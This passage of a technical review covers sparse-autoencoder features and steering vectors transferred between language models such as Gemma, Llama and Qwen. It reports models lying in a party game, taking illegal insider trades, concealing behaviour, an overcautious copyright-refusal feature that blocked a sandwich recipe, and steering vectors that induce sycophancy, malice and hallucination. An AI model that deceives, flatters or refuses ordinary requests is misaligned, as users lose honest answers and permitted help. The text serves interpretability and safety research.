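An approach that takes less compute is to run a small sample of text through both models and compute SVCCA on the activations themselves, before training or loading any dictionary. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fixed a layer in the smaller model and chose the layer in the larger one with the highest score. They matched layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, to layer 33 of Gemma 2 9B, which has 42. Both layers are a little over three quarters of the way through their models.

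### Moving a dictionary through a stitch

Chen and colleagues then learned two maps between the chosen layers, one from the small model to the large one and one back:

up(x) = U x + u

down(y) = W y + w

The matrices U and W change the coordinates and the hidden size, and the vectors u and w shift the result. Let x be the small model's activation at a token and y the large model's. Training lowers this loss, in which error(a, b) is the mean squared difference between two vectors:

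loss = error(up(x), y) + error(down(y), x) + α error(down(up(x)), x) + α error(up(down(y)), y)

The first two terms train each map to predict the other model's activation. The last two train the maps to undo each other, and the team gave them equal weight (α = 1). The team trained the maps on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, without special tokens.

A dictionary for the small model can now work on the large one. The large model's activation goes down through the stitch, the SAE encodes and reconstructs it, and the reconstruction goes back up. In the notation used earlier for an SAE, the code is:

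f = σ(E (W y + w) + b) = σ((E W) y + (E w + b))

and the reconstruction is:

ŷ = U (D f + c) + u = (U D) f + (U c + u)

These formulas have the same form as those of an ordinary SAE. The new detectors are E W, the new directions are U D, the new bias is E w + b, and the new offset is U c + u. So the researcher can compute the new dictionary once and then discard the stitch.

Without further training, these dictionaries fit the large models poorly. The first four rows of the table compare a small model's dictionary on its own model with the same dictionary after transfer to the large model. The last row gives the increase in loss from mapping the large model's activations to the small model's coordinates and back without an SAE.

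| | Pythia 70M to 160M | GPT-2 small to medium | Gemma 2 2B to 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained variance, own model | 17% | 11% | 21% |
| Unexplained variance, after the move | 52% | 39% | 42% |
| Delta loss, own model | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Delta loss, after the move | 2.16 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Loss added by the round trip alone | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The Gemma dictionary leaves 21% of the variance unexplained in the 2B model and 42% in the 9B model. The table has no score for a dictionary trained on the 9B model, so it doesn't show how much worse the transferred dictionary performs by comparison.

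L0, the number of active features, was 77 before the move and 75 after it, although the unexplained variance had doubled. Checking L0 alone would not have revealed the poor fit.

Chen and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions and those in the 9B model have 3,584. All the moved directions come from the 2B model through U, so they span at most 2,304 dimensions of the larger space. In the other 1,280, the reconstruction is the same for every token. For example, if U turns (a, b) into (a, b, 0), no combination of the moved features can reproduce a change in the third number, however many features the dictionary has.

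This limit can't be the whole explanation, because the round trip passes through the same smaller space and adds only 0.04 to the loss in GPT-2, while the moved dictionary adds 0.96. The stitch may keep useful information in parts of the small model's space that that model's own activations rarely use. A dictionary trained on those activations would have few features there, so it would lose that information.

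Another limit of the stitch is that the combined model predicts text worse than either model alone. When the team ran the first 20 layers of the 2B model, used the stitch to map the activation into the 9B model, and ran the rest of the 9B model from there, the loss was 3.28, compared with 2.52 for the 2B model and 2.36 for the 9B model.

### A starting point for training

A moved dictionary is more useful as a starting point for training. In Pythia-160M, training from one reached an explained variance of about 90% with 30–50% less computation than training from random weights. This figure includes the computation for training the stitch, which is about 1% of that for a full SAE run.

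The saving depends on already having a dictionary for the smaller model. A full run for Pythia-70M takes about two thirds as much compute as one for Pythia-160M, so training the Pythia-70M dictionary just for this purpose would use more compute than it saves. The estimates also leave out the compute needed to collect activations from the two models. For narrow dictionaries, the stitch alone can use more compute than it saves. Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in GPT-2, but they didn't repeat the training experiment on Gemma.

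Another drawback is that dead features in the small dictionary tend to stay dead in the new one. The team had switched off the usual loss term for reviving them, to simplify its compute estimates, and suspects that restoring it would help. The new dictionary's directions also stay closer to their starting values than randomly initialized directions do. That makes training faster, but any agreement between the two dictionaries afterwards is partly due to their shared start, as with dictionaries that share a seed.

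### Which features move well

To find out which features transfer successfully, Chen and colleagues multiplied each feature's value by its direct effect on the score of the actual next token, and correlated this product between the small model and the large one. A high correlation means that the transferred feature is active in the same places and affects the prediction in a similar way.

They also divided the features into structural and semantic ones. A language model rewrote sentences to keep the structure but change the topic. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become a sentence about fostering cats, dogs and fish. A feature for the last comma in a list is active in both versions, so it counts as structural, while a feature for food is active only in the first and counts as semantic.

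In GPT-2, structural features consistently transferred fairly well, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. The team suggests that the larger model may use its additional dimensions mainly for more specific meanings. The structural result fits Wang and colleagues' comparison of Pythia and Mamba, in which the simplest features also had the closest matches.

A few features with a known role in GPT-2 small kept it in GPT-2 medium. Two that adjust how confident the model is in its next token had the same characteristics in both models. A third weakens an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block) in both models. In GPT-2 medium it also had the opposite effect on attention, which the team couldn't explain.

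### Steering through a stitch

A stitch can also move a single steering direction between models, using the matrix without a dictionary. Chen and colleagues tested this by steering the language of Gemma's replies. They subtracted the average activation on English sentences from the average on their translations, moved the resulting vector to the other Gemma model, and set the steering strength again for that model. None of the 163 test prompts asked for a particular language. The table gives the share of replies in the target language for six of the 20 languages.

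| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The German vector transfers almost perfectly in both directions, but the Greek one fails almost completely from 2B to 9B. Vectors for languages that are more common in OpenWebText tend to transfer better, probably because the stitch was trained on more text in those languages. A model's own vector isn't always the best one available. For French, the 9B model's own vector worked in only 9% of replies, while the imported one worked in 69%.

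The team also moved vectors for following instructions between the chat versions of the two models, but the results were weaker, especially from the small model to the large one. It computed these vectors at the end of the prompt, close to the special tokens of the chat format. The team had not trained the stitch on those tokens and suspects this caused the poor results. Including conversations in the training text would probably help when stitching Llama chat models.

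All these results come from pairs of models in the same family, trained on the same kind of data and with the same tokenizer. Chen and colleagues list testing across families as future work. A good result from Gemma 2B to 9B is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary would transfer equally well from Llama to Qwen.

### One crosscoder for Llama and Qwen

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. They first had to account for the models' different tokenizers. If Llama has "1989" as one token and Qwen splits it into "198" and "9", Qwen has no single activation for the number.

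Their procedure goes through both token lists together. If the current two tokens spell the same text, it pairs their activations. If they don't, it adds the next token on the side with the shorter text and compares again. For example, if one side has "1989" and the other has "198" followed by "9", it adds the "9" and finds a match. It then pairs the activations at the last token on each side, which they hope reflect the whole stretch of text. On a sample of 1,000 texts, 992 aligned to the end. Seven of the eight failures were conversations.

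The same procedure would let a researcher correlate Llama Scope features with Qwen-Scope features. The earlier correlation studies couldn't do this because they needed a common tokenizer. However, the procedure skips special tokens, so the crosscoder can miss chat-specific features that are active mainly on those tokens.

The crosscoder has 131,072 features. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained it on 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers of the two models, half from web text and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M. It uses BatchTopK, with an average of 200 active features per pair.

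As the comparison of base and chat models showed, an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder favours shared features. The new design, called a dedicated feature crosscoder, reserves part of the dictionary for each model:

Llama reconstruction = shared features + Llama-only features

Qwen reconstruction = shared features + Qwen-only features

In the main experiment, each model had about 6,550 features of its own (5% of the total), and the remaining 118,000 were shared. The loss is the sum of the two models' reconstruction errors and a small term to revive dead features. A Llama-only feature has no direction in Qwen, so training can't turn it into a shared feature to lower Qwen's error.

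The team tested the design on artificial activations from 2,048 known concepts, of which about 50 were exclusive to each model. The design found more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary was smaller than the number of concepts. It also usually mislabeled more shared concepts as exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because a safety auditor can discard a false alarm later but can't examine a feature that was never flagged. On the real models, both designs explained 82% of the variance. *SharedSAE* (2026) also concerns a single feature dictionary for several language models.

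### Moving a sycophancy vector from Llama to Qwen

To check that the shared part really connects the two models, the team used it to translate steering vectors. It started with three vectors from Llama, for sycophancy, evil and hallucination, which came from a method that doesn't involve an SAE. For each one, it took three steps:

1. Find the ten shared features whose Llama directions have the highest cosine similarity with the vector.
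2. Average the Qwen directions of those ten features, weighting each by its cosine similarity.
3. Rescale the result to the length of the original vector.

The translated sycophancy vector made Qwen flatter the user and agree excessively, much as the original did in Llama. The evil vector produced dark, nihilistic replies in Llama and manipulative, predatory ones in Qwen. The hallucination vector made both models invent Nobel Prize winners.

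The team presents these results as example replies, which don't show how often the translation works. The translation is also rough, as no single feature had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with the sycophancy vector, 0.35 with the evil vector or 0.26 with the hallucination vector. The features for the evil vector include torture and manipulation, so their average might make Qwen malicious even if it captured little else about Llama's vector. The hallucination features are harder to connect with the behaviour, since most concern formal, corporate or structured writing. Steering Llama with the average of the same ten features' Llama directions would show how much is lost in the approximation, before any transfer to Qwen.

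### Features exclusive to one model

Among the Qwen-only features, the team found one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Raising the feature produced propaganda, and lowering it produced a more truthful answer. The feature's automatic label mentions only human rights issues, dissent and persecution in China, and the name "CCP alignment" comes from these steering results.

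More specific Qwen-only features concern Taiwan, Hong Kong's political status, and the claim that Chinese loans trap poorer countries in debt. Raising their activations made Qwen bring up the Chinese government's positions in reply to a prompt as general as "What's on your mind?"

The Llama-only part contained a feature for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is superior to other countries. Raising it turned a balanced answer into a strong claim of American superiority, but lowering it had no interpretable effect.

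For each of the two main features, Claude rated replies to 30 prompts at several steering strengths. Each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. When the prompts were about other countries, the steered models' replies still drifted towards the CCP or American superiority, so each feature is specific to one country rather than to propaganda or national pride in general.

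Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political differences. A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, revealed an unexpected difference, a GPT-OSS feature that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Raising it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Suppressing it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reproducing the copyrighted work. The DeepSeek model again had a CCP alignment feature, but because that model is built on Qwen3-8B, this is weaker confirmation than finding the feature in an unrelated model would be.

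### What the exclusivity score measures

The direction of a Llama-only feature has length zero in Qwen because the design requires it, so this can't serve as evidence that the feature is exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore added a separate test. They trained a stitch between the two models, moved a feature's direction through it, and steered each model with its own version of the direction. Claude compared the two sets of replies and rated their similarity from 1 to 5:

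exclusivity score = 6 − similarity

One Llama feature for legal time limits and problems scored 1 because it made both models fixate on the word "problem". Another scored 5, the highest possible score, because it made Llama describe floating islands while Qwen repeated phrases about "the user". All the political features above also scored 5. Features from the reserved parts scored higher overall than the most exclusive-looking features of an ordinary crosscoder.

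A high score can also mean that the stitch is bad. For example, Gemma 2 2B's Greek steering vector worked in only 4% of replies after being moved to the 9B model, so it would probably look exclusive to the 2B model on a test like this. Yet the 9B model's own Greek vector worked in 87% of replies.

A random sample of features with the top score supports the same conclusion. The sample includes Llama features for hiking trails, severe winter weather and travel advice, and Qwen features for leap years, building materials and the web framework Django. It would be surprising if only one of the two models represented these subjects.

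### How much an exclusive feature tells a researcher

Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that most of the exclusive features don't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. This is partly because the researcher sets the number of exclusive features in advance. If Llama and Qwen differed in only 100 features each, the crosscoder would still reserve about 6,550 exclusive features for each model.

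About 4,100 Llama-only and 5,100 Qwen-only features were active and interpretable. These were too many to read, so Claude picked out those that looked relevant to safety or ideology, 351 for Llama and 251 for Qwen. Most concern sexual content, violence, hacking and other general safety topics, and many appear in both lists. For example, both models have an "exclusive" feature for attempts to bypass safety measures. The political features have no counterparts in the other list, which makes it more credible that they are exclusive to one model. The team found no Llama-only feature for the Chinese government's narratives and no Qwen-only feature for American exceptionalism.

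The results also vary from run to run. The team trained the crosscoder with 1%, 3% and 5% of the features reserved for each model, and repeated the 5% version with two more seeds.

| Feature | Model | Ordinary crosscoder | 1% reserved | 3% reserved | 5% reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | Qwen | Found | Found | Found | 3 of 3 runs |
| American exceptionalism | Llama | Not found | Found | Found | 2 of 3 runs |
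| Chinese "debt trap" lending | Qwen | Not found | Not found | Found | 2 of 3 runs |
| Hong Kong | Qwen | Not found | Not found | Not found | 2 of 3 runs |
| Taiwan | Qwen | Not found | Not found | Not found | 2 of 3 runs |
| Origins of COVID-19 | Qwen | Not found | Not found | Not found | 1 of 3 runs |
| Native American history | Llama | Not found | Not found | Not found | 1 of 3 runs |

Only the CCP alignment feature appeared in every run, and even its label varied. In the second 5% run, for instance, it covered authoritarian governments in general, with a focus on communist ones. In the ordinary crosscoder, it ranked 1,898th by relative decoder norm, so a researcher who read only the top 500 features would have missed it. A single run without a given feature is therefore poor evidence that the models don't differ in that respect.

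When a feature is exclusive to one model, the other model may still represent the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Qwen has a distinct direction for CCP alignment with no direct linear counterpart in Llama. Llama could represent the same concept with several features together, or at another layer, since the crosscoder reads just one layer of each model. Similarly, Llama and Qwen refuse similar requests even where the relevant safety feature appears in only one model's list. The team speculates that the other model refuses through a different internal mechanism.

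The method also doesn't show where a difference comes from. The American exceptionalism feature could reflect a deliberate choice in Llama's training or just the text Meta collected. The method may not suit every pair of models either. In early tests on base models and their fine-tuned versions, the reserved parts tended to fill with mirror images of the same features.

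## What it takes to carry a finding to another model

Suppose a researcher finds a feature in Llama 3.3 70B that changes how the model behaves, and then writes that Gemma 3 27B works the same way. This could mean any of three things, each a stronger claim than the one before:

1. Gemma has a similar feature, active on the same kinds of text.
2. Steering that feature changes Gemma's output in the same way as it changes Llama's.
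3. The conclusion about behaviour also holds for Gemma, for example that the feature controls whether the model lies.

Correlating features across models, or finding them in the shared part of a crosscoder, supports only the first claim.

### Why one claim does not establish the next

Features with the same label can have different effects in different models. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) examines features of Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B labelled "AI self-disclaimer" based on the texts that activate them most. Under steering, Qwen's replies switched to a contemplative voice and Gemma's to a collective "we". The label describes when the features are active but doesn't predict how steering them changes the replies.

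A feature can also reappear in another model but have no effect when steered. Earlier work on Gemma 2 2B had found a signal for whether the model recognises a named entity, strongest about a third of the way through the model. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* reports the same signal in a model with more layers, where the best single feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUC of 0.81. Steering one feature had no effect on how well the model's refusals matched its knowledge. Removing 200 features together had a much larger effect than removing 200 random ones, but it induced hallucinations rather than improving calibration.

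The third claim can fail even within one model, because a feature may affect one behaviour that people would call deceptive but not another. Two 2025 studies that steered with features from the same Llama dictionary provide an example.

### Reports of experience in Llama 3.3 70B

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, studied when language models say they have experiences, without claiming that the models are conscious. They used a main prompt that told a model to focus on its own focusing, then asked what it was experiencing. Seven commercial models reported an experience in 66% to 100% of trials. Under three control conditions, including a prompt that asked for ideas about consciousness, six of the seven did so in at most 2% of trials.

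Such reports might be role play. To test this, the team used Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B and chose six features with labels about deception or role play. If the reports were role play, strengthening these features should make such reports more common. After the self-focus prompt, the team added a positive or negative multiple of one feature's direction and asked, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" They ran each setting ten times. The table shows the share of yes answers in the data Berg and colleagues published on their project page.

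| Strength | Average of six features | "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" | "Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 85% | 70% | 100% |
| −0.4 | 75% | 60% | 100% |
| −0.2 | 43% | 40% | 40% |
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| +0.2 | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| +0.4 | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| +0.6 | 10% | 10% | 0% |

Berg and colleagues also steered two to four of the features together. Llama answered yes in 48 of 50 runs with the features suppressed and in 8 of 50 with them amplified, the opposite of what the role-play explanation predicts. They argue that, taken at face value, this implies that the models may be role-playing when they deny having experiences.

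The unsteered rate is uncertain. It is 30% for all six features, so it probably comes from the same ten runs, three of which produced a yes. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Suppression clearly raised the rate, but amplification may have lowered it only a little.

When the team steered the features under the control conditions, Llama never reported an experience in 20 runs per condition. Berg and colleagues conclude that the effect is specific to the self-focus prompt. But the control conditions may simply start from a rate too low for an effect to show. Going from 30% to 96% multiplies the odds of a yes by 56:

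(0.96 / 0.04) / (0.30 / 0.70) = 56

If the chance of a yes after a control prompt is 1 in 10,000, the same push raises it to about 0.6%, and 20 runs would most likely produce no yes answers.

The team also tested the features on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. Llama answered truthfully 44% of the time with the features suppressed and 20% with them amplified. Berg and colleagues suggest that the features may reflect honesty in general. However, both figures come from steered versions of the model, so amplification may just have made the answers worse. A model can also give a false answer on this test because it doesn't know the true one.

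The researchers also tested whether suppression simply undoes safety training. Suppression did not produce violent, toxic, sexual or self-harm content. Amplification had little effect on most of these topics but raised the toxicity rating from 1.00 to 2.05 on a five-point scale.

It is also unclear whether Llama uses these features when it denies being conscious. "Suppression" here means adding the opposite of a feature's direction, which changes the activation even if the feature is inactive. If the six features are at zero during a denial, the denial does not depend on them, and the experiment shows only that adding the opposite of their directions produces yes answers. The October 2025 version of the paper doesn't report the features' values in unsteered replies, or compare the effect of steering them with that of steering random features or a direction from another method.

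### The same features during a lie

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested deception features while models were lying. Each model read the transcript of a party game in which it secretly led the minority side and would win if elected. The other players then asked which side it was on. Lies are easy to score in this game because the prompt states the model's role. All 38 models lied at least once, though the prompt told them to play ruthlessly and some models had very few trials.

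The study used Gemma Scope and Goodfire's dictionaries for the 8B and 70B Llama models. It calls Goodfire's dictionaries "LlamaScope", but they are not the Fudan suite of that name. In Gemma 2, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of the lies. The only reliably active one was labeled "secrecy in interactions".

The team steered more than 100 features in Llama 3.3 70B to the minimum and maximum settings of −1 and +1, including one labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", which also appears in Berg's experiment. Llama kept lying at both settings. Steering itself worked, since turning down a banana feature stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

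DeLeeuw and colleagues list three exceptions in an appendix. Suppressing three features together sometimes prevented the lie but badly damaged coherence. Raising a feature for the wording of formal declarations produced guilty admissions. Raising another for "people falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts it otherwise answered honestly.

The two studies are compatible, because claiming to be conscious and lying in a game are different behaviours. But if the "tactical deception" feature controlled honesty in general, suppressing it should have made Llama more honest in the game, so DeLeeuw's results are evidence against the broader reading of Berg's. The evidence is weak because the paper gives no lying rates for the steered model, so a fall from 100% to 80% could have gone unnoticed. The settings of ±1 were also outside the range Berg and colleagues considered most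 stable, and Goodfire's pirate experiment showed how quickly steering can damage replies.

DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success with 149 prompts about insider trading. Without using labels, they found features that separated replies making the illegal trade from refusals. The most discriminating features in the 8B model included ones for securities regulation and code for executing trades. These may reflect the subject of the text, since a reply that makes a trade discusses trading. For the 70B model, they cite a compressed copy of Llama 3.1, but Goodfire trained the dictionary on Llama 3.3. If they combined the two, the result also depends on how well the dictionary transfers between the models.

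### Repeating the study in Gemma 3 27B

The experiment is practical because Gemma Scope 2 covers the chat version of Gemma 3 27B. *Selectively reducing eval awareness and murder in Gemma 3* describes finding features in this model from their activations and steering them to change its behaviour. The requirements below are drawn from the two deception studies and the evidence on dictionaries, not from a published protocol.

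A researcher should first repeat the Llama result with the downloadable weights, because the strength of 0.6 was a setting in Goodfire's service, which has closed. They should also check how often Gemma answers yes without steering, since amplification cannot lower a rate of zero and suppression cannot raise a rate of 100%.

The search for counterparts should compare activations on shared texts instead of labels, because Berg and colleagues identify the six features only by Goodfire's labels, which may differ from Neuronpedia's. A researcher would run both models on the same honest and deceptive replies, role play and questions about consciousness, then look for Gemma features that are active on the same texts as the six in Llama. Because the tokenizers differ, comparing each feature's highest value in each sentence is simplest. Goodfire's dictionary covers layer 50 of 80, so the search could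 start about five eighths of the way through Gemma's layers.

*When are concealment features learned* ran such a search within Llama 3.3 70B. It compared 3,573 pairs of responses, one concealing a behaviour and one confessing to it, and found 43 features that were consistently more active during concealment. The comparison corrects for the number of features tested; without that correction, a 5% threshold would flag about 3,300 of the dictionary's 65,536 features by chance.

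The counterpart should then reappear in a second SAE training run, since many features do not. Good reconstruction can't replace this check, because SAEs can perform alike without learning the same features, as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes in its subtitle. Other dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 may share a starting point with the first, so the researcher may have to train a new one. If the feature passes both checks, that supports the claim that Gemma has something similar.

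To compare effects, the researcher should scale steering to the size of the activation:

new activation = x + s ‖x‖ d

Here d is the feature's direction, with length one, and s is the strength. With this formula, the same s means the same relative change in both models. Adding a vector of fixed length 20 would instead change an activation of length 100 by 20% but one of length 10,000 by 0.2%. The researcher should also try setting the feature to zero, which has an effect only if the feature was active.

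Random features show how much of the effect any disturbance would produce. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) draws random groups with as many features as the target group and puts them through the same steering and scoring. If r of n random groups have at least as large an effect as the target group, then:

p = (1 + r) / (1 + n)

With six random groups, p cannot fall below 1/7, or 0.14. With 99, it can reach 0.01.

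*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) shows how much steering with random directions can change a model's score. The unsteered model averaged 49.7 for deception by omission. Subtracting six random directions at the highest strength gave scores from 40.2 to 63.8, so a fall to 45 after subtracting a feature's direction would be weak evidence that the feature affects deception.

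Beating random directions is still not enough to show that a finding carries over to another model. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* reports that steering with feature directions hurt performance on unrelated tasks in Qwen, Gemma and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while random directions of the same size did not. A deception feature could therefore have a larger effect than random directions just because it disrupts the model more. Researchers should also compare it with features for unrelated topics and test each steered model on ordinary tasks.

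If an SAE feature fails to reproduce an effect in Gemma, a direction obtained without an SAE can help explain why. One example is the average difference between activations on honest and deceptive replies. If this direction reproduces the effect and the SAE feature doesn't, the problem is probably in the dictionary. If neither does, the finding may not hold in Gemma. But the choice of deceptive replies matters. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, subtracting a direction taken from responses with instructed lies lowered the fabrication score from 6.2 to 2.0, while subtracting one taken from responses with spontaneous lies raised it to 20.4 at the same strength.

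Passing these controls would support the claim that the feature has the same causal effect. The behavioural conclusion requires measuring the behaviour directly. To rule out a general push towards "yes", the researcher should also ask the reverse question, such as whether the model is free of any experience. A conclusion about honesty requires a task in which the model has the true answer, such as DeLeeuw's game. The reports themselves are also in dispute. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026), which calls Berg's study the closest to its own, reaches the negative conclusion in its title.

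Finally, the researcher should report every feature tried, including those that did nothing. With ten runs and a yes rate of 30%, a feature with no effect has about a 5% chance of producing six or more yes answers, so about five in 100 such features would look promising at any one setting. Luck probably doesn't explain the results for Berg's six features, because their yes rates change consistently over many settings, but it could easily mislead someone who tests Gemma features at a single strength.

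### Findings that carried over

Some findings do hold in more than one model, though in most cases the evidence covers only part of these requirements. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, used SAE features to decide what a model's training examples lack. For a task such as detecting toxic requests, they first find the relevant features that are active in a large collection of texts. They then measure how many of these the training examples also activate:

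coverage = relevant features active in the training examples / relevant features active in the large collection

A language model writes new examples from the description of each missing feature, and the team keeps those that activate the feature strongly. For one missing feature, which was active on questions about robbery, the model wrote a question about stealing from a rich neighbour.

In the first experiment, the features and the new text both came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The team fine-tuned three models on this text and measured toxicity detection with AUPRC, which is 100% when every toxic request ranks above every harmless one.

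| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 39.0% | 49.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 27.7% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 51.4% | 68.2% |

The second experiment tested each of the three models as the source of the features, the writer of the new text and the model to fine-tune, in all 27 combinations. Qwen was much better than Llama at the task to begin with, yet it did better with Llama's features than with its own, whichever model wrote the text. The gain in AUPRC ranged from 1.60% to 5.13%.

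Li and colleagues see this as a sign that the three model families share a feature space, but the result could occur without one, because only text passes from one model to another. Llama's features provide a list of missing topics, and examples on those topics could help any model, however it represents them. The advantage may also come from Llama's dictionary rather than from Llama itself, which the team could check by training a second dictionary for each model.

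The gain in the first experiment doesn't depend on SAEs either. In the paper's main comparison, six of seven methods that generate training text without an SAE raised Llama's score to between 49.5% and 58.8%, all above the 49.1% in the table. The SAE method scored highest, at 62.6%, so the features seem useful. But the improvement in Mistral and Qwen could come largely from having more examples of toxic requests.

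A method for finding useful features can also carry over to another model when the features themselves don't. In *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026) looked for features that were prominent when a model solved a problem correctly in English but not when it failed on the same problem in another language. Strengthening these features raised accuracy in every language and benchmark tested, in both Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each model had its own dictionary, and the team selected features separately for each model.

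The gains were small, and the controls on Gemma gave mixed results. On one mathematics benchmark, accuracy in Korean rose from 49.2% to 52.4% with the selected features and fell to 46.8% with random ones. In Vietnamese, random features did slightly better than the selected ones (52.3% against 51.8%). Suppression gave clearer results. Suppressing the features selected for Korean lowered accuracy in English from 56.9% to 50.2%, while suppressing random ones lowered it only to 55.1%.

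Two findings from Anthropic's Claude have also reappeared in open models. Anthropic asked Claude to write a sentence while either thinking about an unrelated concept or avoiding thinking about it. Claude represented the concept more strongly when told to think about it. *Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B* reports the same effect, including in measurements with Gemma Scope 2. This result supports a conclusion about the model's internal behaviour and doesn't require any feature of Claude to match one of Gemma's. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's main results on features and steering with open SAEs for Llama 3.1. Basic feature extraction and steering worked, but they urge considerable caution about the larger claims.

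Moving an intervention to another model tests the second claim more directly. Jiralerspong and Bricken translated a sycophancy vector from Llama to Qwen, and Qwen then flattered users, although they showed this only with example replies. Bello and colleagues (2025) call the idea behind such work the linear representation transferability hypothesis, and propose using small models to steer large ones.

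### What shared causes could explain

Agreement between models can result from similar training, in which case it is weak evidence about language models in general. Developers train on overlapping web text, so most models have seen text about robbery, pirates and deception, and any good dictionary should have features for these subjects. Developers also commonly train chat models to deny being conscious. If steering affected Gemma's denials as it does Llama's, similar fine-tuning could be the reason.

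A shared prompt can also make models' answers agree. Berg and colleagues asked GPT, Claude and Gemini models to describe their current state in five adjectives. After the self-focus prompt, the average cosine similarity between the descriptions was 0.657, compared with 0.587 to 0.628 in the control conditions. The team considers this surprising for models trained independently, but typical answers included "focused", "present", "self-referential" and "disciplined", and the prompt contains all of these words or close relatives of them. When asked to write an informative history of Rome, models often chose "informative" and "historical".

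If Llama and Gemma agree on a finding because both learned from similar conversations, the finding can still be true of both, but it may not hold in a model trained on different conversations. Base models are a useful test of findings about consciousness reports, because they have not had the fine-tuning that teaches a chat model to deny having experiences. Replicating a finding in a model trained on different text, or in one whose developer does not train such denials, would also be stronger evidence than replicating it in another chat model trained much like Llama.
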